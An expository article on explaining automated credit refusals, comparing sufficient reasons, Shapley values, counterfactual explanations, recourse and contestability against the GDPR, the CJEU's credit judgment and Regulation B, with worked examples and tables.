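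Because the guarantee covers every possible input, including applicants who could not exist, sufficient reasons tend to be long when a model has many features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) therefore allows rare exceptions. In its loan example, a long rule can shrink to two conditions, on income and on the ratio of debt to income, with an estimate of how often the rule fails. For the four-factor applicant, the best pair would be history and utilisation, which lead to refusal in three of the four combinations of the other two factors. That figure treats all combinations as equally likely. If few applicants had delinquencies or inquiries, the pair would lead to refusal much less often, so the lender again has to choose whom to compare her with.

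### Shapley values that favour an irrelevant input

Huang and Marques-Silva use sufficient reasons to criticise SHAP. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked inputs in the same order. They also found that even exact values can mislead, by giving zero to relevant inputs and nonzero values to irrelevant ones.

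*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with only two inputs.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1. Since input 1 alone fixes the output at 1, it is the only sufficient reason and input 2 is irrelevant. SHAP uses the average output, which is 0.75 if neither input is known, 1 if only input 1 is known, and 1.25 if only input 2 is known. Input 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which average to a Shapley value of zero. Input 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The irrelevant input gets the higher value because two of the averages include cases where input 1 is 0, although the outputs in those cases have no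 bearing on what fixes the output in this one.

The problem also affects yes-or-no decisions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant input has a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

The critics have answered some likely objections, including that they tested only one definition of Shapley values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that this definition is the established one, from Lundberg and Lee among others. Switching to baseline Shapley would not help in the small example, because with a reference of 0 for both inputs it gives 0.5 to input 1 and 1 to input 2.

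A better defence is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. They divide the gap between this output and a reference, and input 2 contributes to that gap when the inputs are added in some orders. Relevance also depends on what needs explaining. If a lender refused everyone with an output above 0.9, a value of 1 for either input would guarantee refusal, so input 2 would be relevant. Still, a lender would find it hard to defend a "principal reason" that could take any value without affecting the decision. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the counterexamples mostly use small functions and assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

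Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but basing the value of each set of factors on a logical definition of explanation. In a simple version, a set has value 1 if it guarantees the refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The four-factor applicant's history and utilisation then get 5/12 each, and delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each, which reverses the ranking in her notice.

### Features that help without predicting the outcome

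An explanation can also describe the model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose an applicant's card balance is the sum of her underlying debt, which predicts default, and seasonal spending, which doesn't. A model given both the balance and the seasonal spending can subtract the seasonal spending from the balance to recover the underlying debt. Seasonal spending then gets as much weight as the balance, although people who spend more in December are no more likely to default. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

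Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a similar example and argue that an attribution should mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They list Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that fail this condition. Faithfulness measures don't detect the failure, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

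Interpretable models have the same problem. The best model in the example is a simple subtraction, and its weights mislead even though anyone can read them. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) also describes misleading weights in additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, and proposes a correction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that importance measures need information about the causal relations between features, which a lender may not have.

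The objection is weaker for a refusal letter, because the model did use seasonal spending and the lender has to name it if it was a principal reason. An applicant refused partly because of low seasonal spending would get an accurate reason that makes little sense to her. The danger is that she, or the bank's own staff, will conclude that people who spend little in December are bad risks.

Discrimination audits are more difficult. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a credit model that uses age only to correct other variables for age-related effects. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a weight on sex may make the model's output independent of sex. An auditor who sees only the attribution cannot distinguish such a correction from direct discrimination. Even knowing that the feature is used as a correction doesn't settle the legal question, since two applicants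 who differ only in age or sex could still receive different scores.

### The cost of computing exact answers

Exact Shapley values require a score for every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. With ten features, a computer can score all 1,024 sets almost instantly against a single reference profile, but the number of sets soon becomes too large to handle as features are added. SHAP requires even more computation because it scores each set by averaging over many inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva consider exact calculation generally unrealistic.

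Trees are an exception. For a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees, algorithms can compute Shapley values in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If an ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' values, so a program can handle 500 trees one after another. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that if the definition were changed to always give irrelevant features zero and relevant features a nonzero value, no polynomial-time algorithm could exist for these circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

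Computing sufficient reasons for a neural network's decisions is hard for a similar reason. Whenever the program tries to free an input, it has to prove that no combination of values for the free inputs reverses the decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such verification queries are NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers all of them in polynomial time. The paper's method first finds a sufficient set for a smaller, simplified network, built so that any set sufficient there is also sufficient for the original. The set may be longer than necessary, and the program refines the network step by step to shorten it, but the set is guaranteed to be sufficient throughout. An error in a sampled Shapley value, by contrast, can put the wrong reason in the letter.

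By March 2026, researchers had applied formal explanation to networks that Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe in *FAME* as medium- to large-scale. Their method calculates cautious limits on the output while many inputs vary at once, and discards inputs that cannot push the output across the decision boundary. It produced shorter explanations in less time than the earlier method VERIX+. They describe it as the first method to reach large networks while reducing the length of explanations. State-of-the-art models remain out of reach, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). A credit network with 12,301 parameters is tiny by comparison, so for a lender using one, computation is probably a smaller obstacle than the length of the list of inputs in the explanation.

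Neural additive models take much less computation to explain. They add up the outputs of small networks, each of which reads a single feature, so a program can work out separately how far each feature could move the score. It then sorts the features by that amount and finds how many can vary without changing the outcome. The number of queries this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A person can do the same calculation by hand for a scorecard. The woman who wanted 8,000 euros missed the pass mark by 20 points, so the bank can leave out any characteristics that together could have added fewer than 20 points. The remaining characteristics still guarantee the refusal.

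## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

A sufficient reason identifies the facts that guaranteed an applicant's refusal, but she may care more about which facts would have got her the loan. According to the CJEU's judgment in the Austrian credit case, available on BAILII, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, for example, "If you had used less than 30% of your credit limit, you would have got the loan."

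The CJEU left this to the Vienna court and did not make it a general rule. The judgment also requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the controller used. A counterfactual includes only the data that would have had to be different to change the decision. If a lender's model uses 40 features and the lender tells an applicant about one, she learns nothing about the other 39. A counterfactual is therefore probably not a complete explanation under the GDPR.

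State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including similar cases with a different outcome. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts said the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, and the researchers designed the study before the CJEU's judgment.

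### Searching for the nearest approved profile

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the standard method. Their program looks for an altered profile x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's profile x but gets the desired output y′. It solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the gap between the model's output for the altered profile and the target, and d is the distance between the two profiles. The weight λ determines how much missing the target counts. If λ is small, the best solution barely changes the profile and misses the target, so the program raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough. Unlike in training, the model's parameters stay fixed while the program adjusts the data. The search can get stuck at a profile that is not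 the closest one, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

They suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values for that feature and their median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

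Wachter and colleagues pointed out that deep networks can have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. They doubted that anyone could explain the logic of such a network to a layperson. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works inside. The lender still needs access to the model. The search program uses the network's gradients. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so the lender needs another search method for it.

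A lender can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered profile and seeing whether the decision changes. A feature ranking from LIME or SHAP has no equally simple test.

### Three ways to reverse one refusal

The four-factor applicant has a score of 4HU + 3D + 2.5I = 9.5. Either a longer history (H) or lower utilisation (U) would have brought the score below the threshold of 6. Correcting only the delinquency (D) or only the inquiries (I) would not have been enough, but correcting both would have reduced the score to 4.

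She therefore has three reversing sets, meaning the smallest sets of factors whose correction reverses the refusal: H alone, U alone, and D together with I. The table shows which of these factors also appear in her two sufficient reasons and in the notice based on her Shapley values.

| Reversing set | In the sufficient reason H, U, D | In the sufficient reason H, U, I | In the notice (D and I) |
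|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | None |
| U | U | U | None |
| D and I | D | I | D and I |

The notice misses two of the three reversing sets, but each sufficient reason contains at least one member of every set. This overlap occurs in any model. If a sufficient reason shared no factor with a reversing set, the applicant could correct the whole set without changing the sufficient reason. The lender would then have to both refuse and approve her.

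*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the connection also holds in the other direction, since the sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every reversing set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that an input belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some reversing set. A counterfactual without unnecessary changes therefore never includes an irrelevant input, whereas Shapley values sometimes assign importance to one.

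But a lender that tells her only "with low utilisation, you would have got the loan" leaves out delinquency and inquiries, which have the largest Shapley values. Regulation B does not allow a creditor to omit a principal reason. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that principal reasons justify a decision by naming the applicant's greatest deficiencies, while counterfactuals give her practical guidance. An American lender could add a counterfactual to the principal reasons in its notice, but probably could not replace them with one.

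The applicant might also wrongly conclude that her utilisation has to change, when a longer history would also work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single family of sufficient-reason explanations.

### Choosing among valid answers

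All three of her counterfactuals are true, and neither the CJEU's judgment nor Regulation B contains a rule for choosing between them. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, because the closest one may depend on something they cannot change. Giving all three works well, but a model with 40 features can produce far more counterfactuals, and the CJEU requires a concise explanation.

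A lender that shortens the list can choose what suits its own interests. For example, Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns the lender the most. This doesn't help her if she would only accept a cheaper loan, and she may not realise that one was possible.

Choosing the closest counterfactual is less objective than it seems, because the distance measure depends on the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's scaling might treat an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of annual income, while a competitor's might treat it as equivalent to $10,000. If an applicant could get the loan with either one more year in her job or $7,000 more income, the extra year would be the closest counterfactual for the first lender, because $7,000 is equivalent to 1.4 years on its scale. For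 the competitor, $7,000 is equivalent to 0.7 years, so the extra income would be closest. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant.

The formula doesn't work for some features. If more than half of applicants have no late payments, the median absolute deviation of that feature is zero, and the program would have to divide by zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. This is a reasonable solution, but it is another choice that can alter the advice.

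It would make more sense to measure each change by the money, time or effort it would take the applicant. But these differ from person to person, and Barocas and colleagues object that a lender could only learn them by collecting more personal data, such as data about her health, family and plans. The easiest change may also be a poor guide to why she was refused. If a model relies heavily on race, an explanation that mentions only what she can change leaves this out.

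### Changes that nobody can make

Because the search treats a profile as a list of numbers, it can return one that no real person could have. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The data coded white students as 0 and Black students as 1. When the search used a simple distance measure that ignored the features' different scales, it proposed race values such as 0.3 and −1. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages were 2.7 and 3.7.

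Scaling the features corrected the problem with the grades. For one Black student, the program then found that scoring 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and being white would have led to an average prediction. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model's output depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

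Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turn common-sense limits on changes into equations. For example, an applicant cannot choose a different age, her number of late payments must be a whole number, and she cannot have a savings balance without a savings account. Each feature's score is the proportion of possible changes to it that would reverse the decision. In one example, a model refuses an applicant with three loans but would approve her with two loans or none, though not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

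The example also shows why a counterfactual should include the size of the change needed. "Reduce your number of loans" is bad advice for someone who pays off two of the three loans. Barocas and colleagues recommend caution with any model that does not guarantee steady improvement as an applicant moves in the recommended direction, since applicants often fall short of a target or overshoot it.

Cheon and colleagues also compared these scores with attribution-based explanations of credit decisions. Such explanations can be accurate and still be useless as advice. In one example, a tree ensemble refused an applicant a loan, and SHAP highlighted four features. She could not change some of them, such as her age, and no change to the others, such as her credit utilisation, would have got her the loan. Only two features, her monthly income and whether she had several credit lines, could have reversed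 the decision, and SHAP highlighted neither.

Some applicants cannot make any change that would get them approved. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. The researchers suggest withholding the explanation in such cases and alerting developers or regulators. The alert is a good idea, but Regulation B still requires a creditor to give the applicant its reasons, and age would be an important one.

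### Changes that bring other changes with them

Counterfactual methods usually assume that a person can change one feature and keep the rest as they are. Barocas and colleagues use income and time in a job to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each 1,000 euros of annual income and four points for each year in their present job, and requires 50 points for a loan. An applicant who earns 36,000 euros and has been in her job for two years has 44 points. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 42,000 euros. But if she changes jobs to earn that much, she loses the eight points for her two years and has only 42.

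If she finds a new job at that salary, her time in the job falls to zero and she has 42 points, fewer than before. If she stays for another year and gets a raise of 2,000 euros, she has 38 + 12 = 50 points and gets the loan, although her income is well below the figure in the explanation. The explanation was correct about the model, but following it in the most obvious way would make her worse off. The lender could have warned her not to change jobs, but a counterfactual doesn't normally list the features that must stay the same.

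Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores such connections. They argue that lenders would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. They also note that treating features as independent is sensible when a person is checking her data for errors, because a mistake in her recorded income doesn't affect her recorded time in the job. This argument is convincing for someone contesting a decision, but not for someone planning to change jobs.

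### Advice that expires when the model changes

An applicant may need months to follow the advice, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how often counterfactuals remain valid after such changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four data sets and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions used more data or different samples of the training data, while others had different random starting values or a different number of layers. The methods that generated the counterfactuals had no access to these versions.

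The table shows average results for HELOC, a data set with 8,291 records of applicants for home equity credit. The last column gives the average change per feature, in units of that feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | How it prepares for a new model | Counterfactuals still approved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It does not | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the network's parameters | 94.7% | 0.363 |
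| BetaRCE | Tests 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Covers all parameter changes within a small range | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | Moves to a profile where small variations rarely matter | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher threshold | 100% | 1.367 |

The original method did little better than chance, probably because it looks for the smallest sufficient change. It therefore stops very close to the approval threshold, where a slight shift of the threshold can turn approval back into refusal. RobX avoids this by going well past the threshold, but the changes are more than twice as large, or more than three times as large in its strict version. An applicant might have to pay off far more debt than the current model requires.

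APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off on HELOC, but it did much worse on a small medical data set. 94% of its counterfactuals for that data remained valid after small changes to the network's parameters, but only 11% did after retraining from different random starting values. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the small parameter changes. Across the four data sets, those changes altered less than 1% of the networks' decisions, while retraining on a new sample of the data altered almost 5%. A lender that advertises "guaranteed" advice should therefore state which model changes the guarantee covers.

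The benchmark did not include tree ensembles or check whether people could make the recommended changes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), other researchers have developed counterfactuals for random forests that come with a probability of remaining valid after the model is retrained. Others compute a region of acceptable profiles, which should help applicants who cannot meet an exact figure.

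The lender could also solve the problem without a new algorithm. Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could judge a returning applicant with the old model, or promise her the loan if she meets the stated conditions within a set period. The lender would then bear the risk of a model change. Neither Regulation B nor the CJEU's judgment requires such a promise.

### Better scores and better borrowers

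A lender has good reason to hesitate before making that promise, because a person can improve her score without becoming more likely to repay. If she pays off her credit card with money borrowed from a relative, for example, her utilisation falls but she owes as much as before. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the true outcome. In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in, but she would be just as infectious. They argue that a decision maker that guarantees acceptance for such actions commits itself to wrong decisions.

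Recourse is the general term for steps that lead to a better decision in future. König and colleagues propose recommending the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 means that the true outcome is good, for example that the applicant would repay, and do(a) means that she carries out the action. The threshold γ is the required probability of success. This condition is on the true outcome, whereas the method of Wachter and colleagues places its condition on the model's output. The change rules out cough drops, but it requires the decision maker to know what causes the outcome, and an ordinary credit model doesn't contain that information.

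Advice that improves only the score can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) describe a company that uses a model to select software engineers for interviews. The model gives higher scores to candidates who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website for sharing code, because good candidates often do. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Once the model is retrained, activity will no longer raise a candidate's score, and the people who followed the advice will be rejected. Advice to get a master's degree should keep working, because studying makes people better engineers.

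The researchers tested this in simulations and with data on college admissions, where the model predicted first-year grades. They refitted the model on a mixture of original applicants and applicants who had followed its advice. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals then fell by nearly 80%. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice did not change in any setting. These results show how badly standard advice can fail, but not how often it does, because the researchers deliberately made it easier to raise only the score than to make real improvements.

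Advice can fail even when it recommends a real improvement. In a constructed example, the original model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor much GitHub activity, and all of them work poorly on their own. If they get degrees and reapply, a degree becomes a weaker sign of ability. Once these reapplicants make up 20% of the data, the new model rejects everyone with a degree and high activity.

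Improvement-focused advice is probably better for both borrowers and lenders, but it isn't the explanation the law requires. König and colleagues (2022) note that an explanation for contesting a decision must reflect the model's own grounds, while good advice depends on causes outside the model. If the model refused someone because of low GitHub activity, "get a master's degree" may be excellent advice, but it doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied". A decision maker that wants to help people improve would therefore have to give this advice in addition to the legally required explanation.

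## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge the decision

In the Austrian credit case, the CJEU said the purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people understand an automated decision and challenge it. According to Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, the judgment arguably settled a long debate about whether EU law contains such a right. But an applicant can fully understand an accurate explanation of her refusal and still have no grounds for a challenge to put to the bank's reviewer. Contestability, her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed, requires evidence of a mistake. It differs from recourse, which assumes the refusal was right and concerns what she could change to get a different result.

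### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define mistakes by holding decision makers to their own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The normatively correct decision, with 1 for approval, is then

d* = y

The lender can't observe y, so it accepts some risk and approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. If p(x) is the true probability that a person with data x repays, the epistemically correct decision is

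d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the data on file, x̃, which may contain errors. The decision it actually makes is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank estimated a 13% risk that the woman who wanted 8,000 euros would default, above its limit of 10%. Her estimated probability of repaying was 0.87, below the threshold τ of 0.9. The refusal was epistemically incorrect if only 8% of people with her data actually default. If 13% is right but she would have repaid, the refusal was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

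That second situation is very common. Of 100 applicants with a true risk of 13%, 87 would have repaid, and the bank refuses all of them to avoid 13 defaults. She gains little by insisting that she would have repaid, because the bank already assumes that she probably would. She needs evidence that distinguishes her from the 13 who would have defaulted.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern profiles near the applicant's and not her own case.

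| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match what she would in fact have done | Facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what her true data warrant | Wrong data on file; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some profile near hers | A counterfactual or Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
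| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some profile near hers | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse its decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so a model's error on a profile similar to the applicant's is weak evidence that it decided her case wrongly.

### Why a strange explanation proves little

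The usual argument for explanations, which Selbst and Barocas set out in 2018, is that people can compare them with common sense and object if the model is doing something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 marks, but it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight for this applicant, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely.

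The counterfactual gives the applicant a reason to complain, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, an intuition that Freiesleben and colleagues call the continuity rule. The rule has exceptions, such as a legal age limit that separates a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If it applies here, one of the tree's two decisions must be wrong. The mistake could be the refusal, in which case the applicant should get the loan, or it could be approving the larger request, in which case she should get neither loan.

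A correct decision can come with a strange explanation, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose the feature ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repaying. The lender approves people whose probability is above 50%. Its model's estimate is twice the true probability for feature values up to 0.5, then falls towards zero for higher values. The table slightly adapts the original counterexamples.

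| Feature value | True probability of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 can point to a nearly identical applicant at 0.26 whom the model would approve. That approval would be a mistake, but the model's decision about her is correct. At 0.60, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true probability rises. The estimate there is badly wrong, but the model still decides correctly about everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. A conflict with LIME is therefore weaker evidence than a conflict with a counterfactual, because a wrong probability need not lead to a wrong decision. It is evidence at all only if LIME's surrogate fits the model closely enough.

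Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about Anchors, the method that produces short if-then rules, has a gap. The intuition in this case is a reason rule, a claim that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. They conclude that a conflict between a correct reason rule and an Anchors rule again proves only that there is an error somewhere nearby. But in their counterexample the applicant's value is 0.55 and the reason rule applies to values below 0.5, so the rule doesn't cover the applicant. If a correct reason rule does cover an applicant and requires approval, her own refusal is wrong. She doesn't need Anchors to show this, because the reason rule and the refusal are enough. Her difficulty is convincing the lender that the rule is correct, since even a widely shared intuition can be wrong. For example, large debts can outweigh a high salary, which many people think should suffice for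 a loan.

The German example also makes the critics' case against explanation look a little stronger than it is. The tree had no depth limit and classified 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data are good risks. A lender with a well-built model would produce fewer explanations as odd as this one. But the reasoning about counterfactuals and LIME doesn't depend on the quality of the tree, and a better model would give applicants even less to object to.

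### Errors in the data

Wrong data are the most practical ground for a challenge. An applicant may be able to prove that the lender's data about her were wrong. If the model would approve her with the correct data, and if it decides correctly when its data are correct, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The lender can hardly dispute the second condition without casting doubt on its own model.

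Correcting an error in an applicant's data does not always change the decision. If the delinquency in the four-factor applicant's file belongs to someone with the same name, her score stays above the threshold after the correction and she is still refused, but if the lender recorded her utilisation wrongly, correcting that alone should get her the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people see the data used about them and get "what-if" access, meaning they can run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

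They go further and conclude that the usual explanations are not an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR's right to contest. This underrates how much an explanation can help someone looking for errors. Suppose a notice gives a missed mortgage payment as a principal reason, and the applicant has never had a mortgage. She can spot the error from the notice, although the notice proves nothing about the model. A complete list of her data would also contain the false entry, but if the list has 400 items, she may not notice it. The explanation shows her which entry to check, and she can use her bank statements to prove that it is false.

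The form of the explanation then affects whether a person can find an error to challenge. As Shanklin and colleagues pointed out, the four-factor applicant's notice gives her no reason to check her utilisation. A sufficient reason, such as the combination of history, utilisation and delinquency, would help her more. If those three entries are correct, no correction elsewhere can reverse the refusal. By contrast, both entries in the notice could be correct while an error in a third caused the refusal.

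An explanation can also reveal that the lender used forbidden data, such as health data under the Consumer Credit Directive. The applicant can object to this even if the data help predict default. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such objections. They take the lender's aims and threshold as given and consider only whether the lender judged the facts correctly. They acknowledge that a model can be epistemically correct and still discriminate. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know which facts the model used, and a faithful explanation can show her at least some of them.

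### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves many choices that nobody can fully justify, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices may produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues compare models that come from the same data and selection process and pass the same performance test. They don't consider equal accuracy enough, because the models should also reflect the same background knowledge about lending.

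Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. The epistemically correct decision is one or the other. If it is refusal, 30 models are wrong about her, and if it is approval, 70 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. In general,

probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

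The models can disagree in this way because all their estimates lie close to the threshold, or because their estimates are far apart and the data contain little information about people like her.

The formula supports a more modest claim than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who list multiplicity among the evidence that can be enough to overturn a decision. The bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal was probably wrong. It also describes a random draw from the possible models, not the model the bank chose. In the example, the bank could reply that 70 of its 100 models agree with the refusal. A split is a good reason to send a case to a human reviewer or ask for more information, but it does little to justify approving the loan outright.

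Models that agree can also all be wrong. The theorem assumes that the data are correct, and if all 100 models rely on the same false entry in her file, they may all refuse her and the bound will be zero. Small samples of models also underestimate the bound on average. Two models drawn from the same pool give an estimate of 50% if they disagree and zero if they agree. They disagree 42% of the time, so the estimate averages 21%, while the true bound is 30%.

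The published figures for the German credit trees give a rough idea of how much the choice of model can matter to borrowers. Besides the deep tree, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a shallow one with at most three questions in a row, which classified about 73% of the 200 test cases correctly.

| | Shallow tree | Deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks refused, out of 140 | 10 | 37 |
| Bad risks refused, out of 60 | 16 | 33 |
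| All refusals, out of 200 | 26 | 70 |

These counts follow from the accuracy and error rates in the paper. The trees must have disagreed about at least 44 of the 200 people, or 22%. This is an imperfect measure of predictive multiplicity, because the shallow tree was five percentage points more accurate, which would have given a lender a reason to prefer it. But someone who saw only the accuracy figures, 73% and 68%, would have little reason to suspect that one tree refuses more than twice as many people as the other.

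The researchers want lenders to report the split to each applicant, using models drawn at random and without regard to her data. Otherwise, a lender could choose models that agree. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to this information, partly because Recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical procedures that minimise errors. This argument is weak, because recitals aren't binding and the procedure "actually applied" doesn't obviously include 99 models that the lender never used. The case for a right to submit further evidence is much stronger, since Article 22(3) expressly lets people state their point of view.

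### Facts the model never considered

A decision that fits the data on file can turn out to be wrong when further facts come to light. A student whom software has flagged for cheating may have dated drafts and handwritten notes that show how she wrote the essay. An applicant with two late payments may be able to prove that her employer went bankrupt and that she has since found a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and rely on the old principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

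They support the principle with a theorem. A model that makes the best possible use of the original data plus the new facts should make, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than one that makes the best possible use of the original data alone. As stated, this holds in general only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 91% chance of repaying, and a lender requires more than 90%. It approves everyone, and 18 default. Now suppose the new facts show that half of them have a 94% chance and the other half 88%. The lender then makes 94 mistakes instead of 18, because it approves the first group, of whom six default, and refuses the second, of whom 88 would have repaid.

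The principle still holds if some mistakes count for more than others. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment in effect gives one default the same weight as nine lost customers. On that scale, its losses fall from 162 units to 142. So lenders have a good reason to consider new evidence, even though it won't necessarily reduce the number of people they misjudge.

It is harder to decide what the evidence is worth. The lender has no model that includes the bankruptcy of an applicant's employer, so it can't just recalculate the result. The applicant has to explain why this fact makes her a better risk, and someone at the lender has to judge her argument. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the process as a negotiation, and they admit it works best when both sides want the correct result. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the lender doesn't want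 to reopen the case.

### Justification instead of explanation

A reviewer who hears such an argument must decide whether the refusal was justified, and knowing how the model computed its score answers only part of that question. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues against technical explanations using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood, but the judgment is expected to show that facts and law support the result, not to describe what happened in the judge's brain. On this view, a list of Shapley values belongs to the context of discovery and doesn't give applicants the justification they need.

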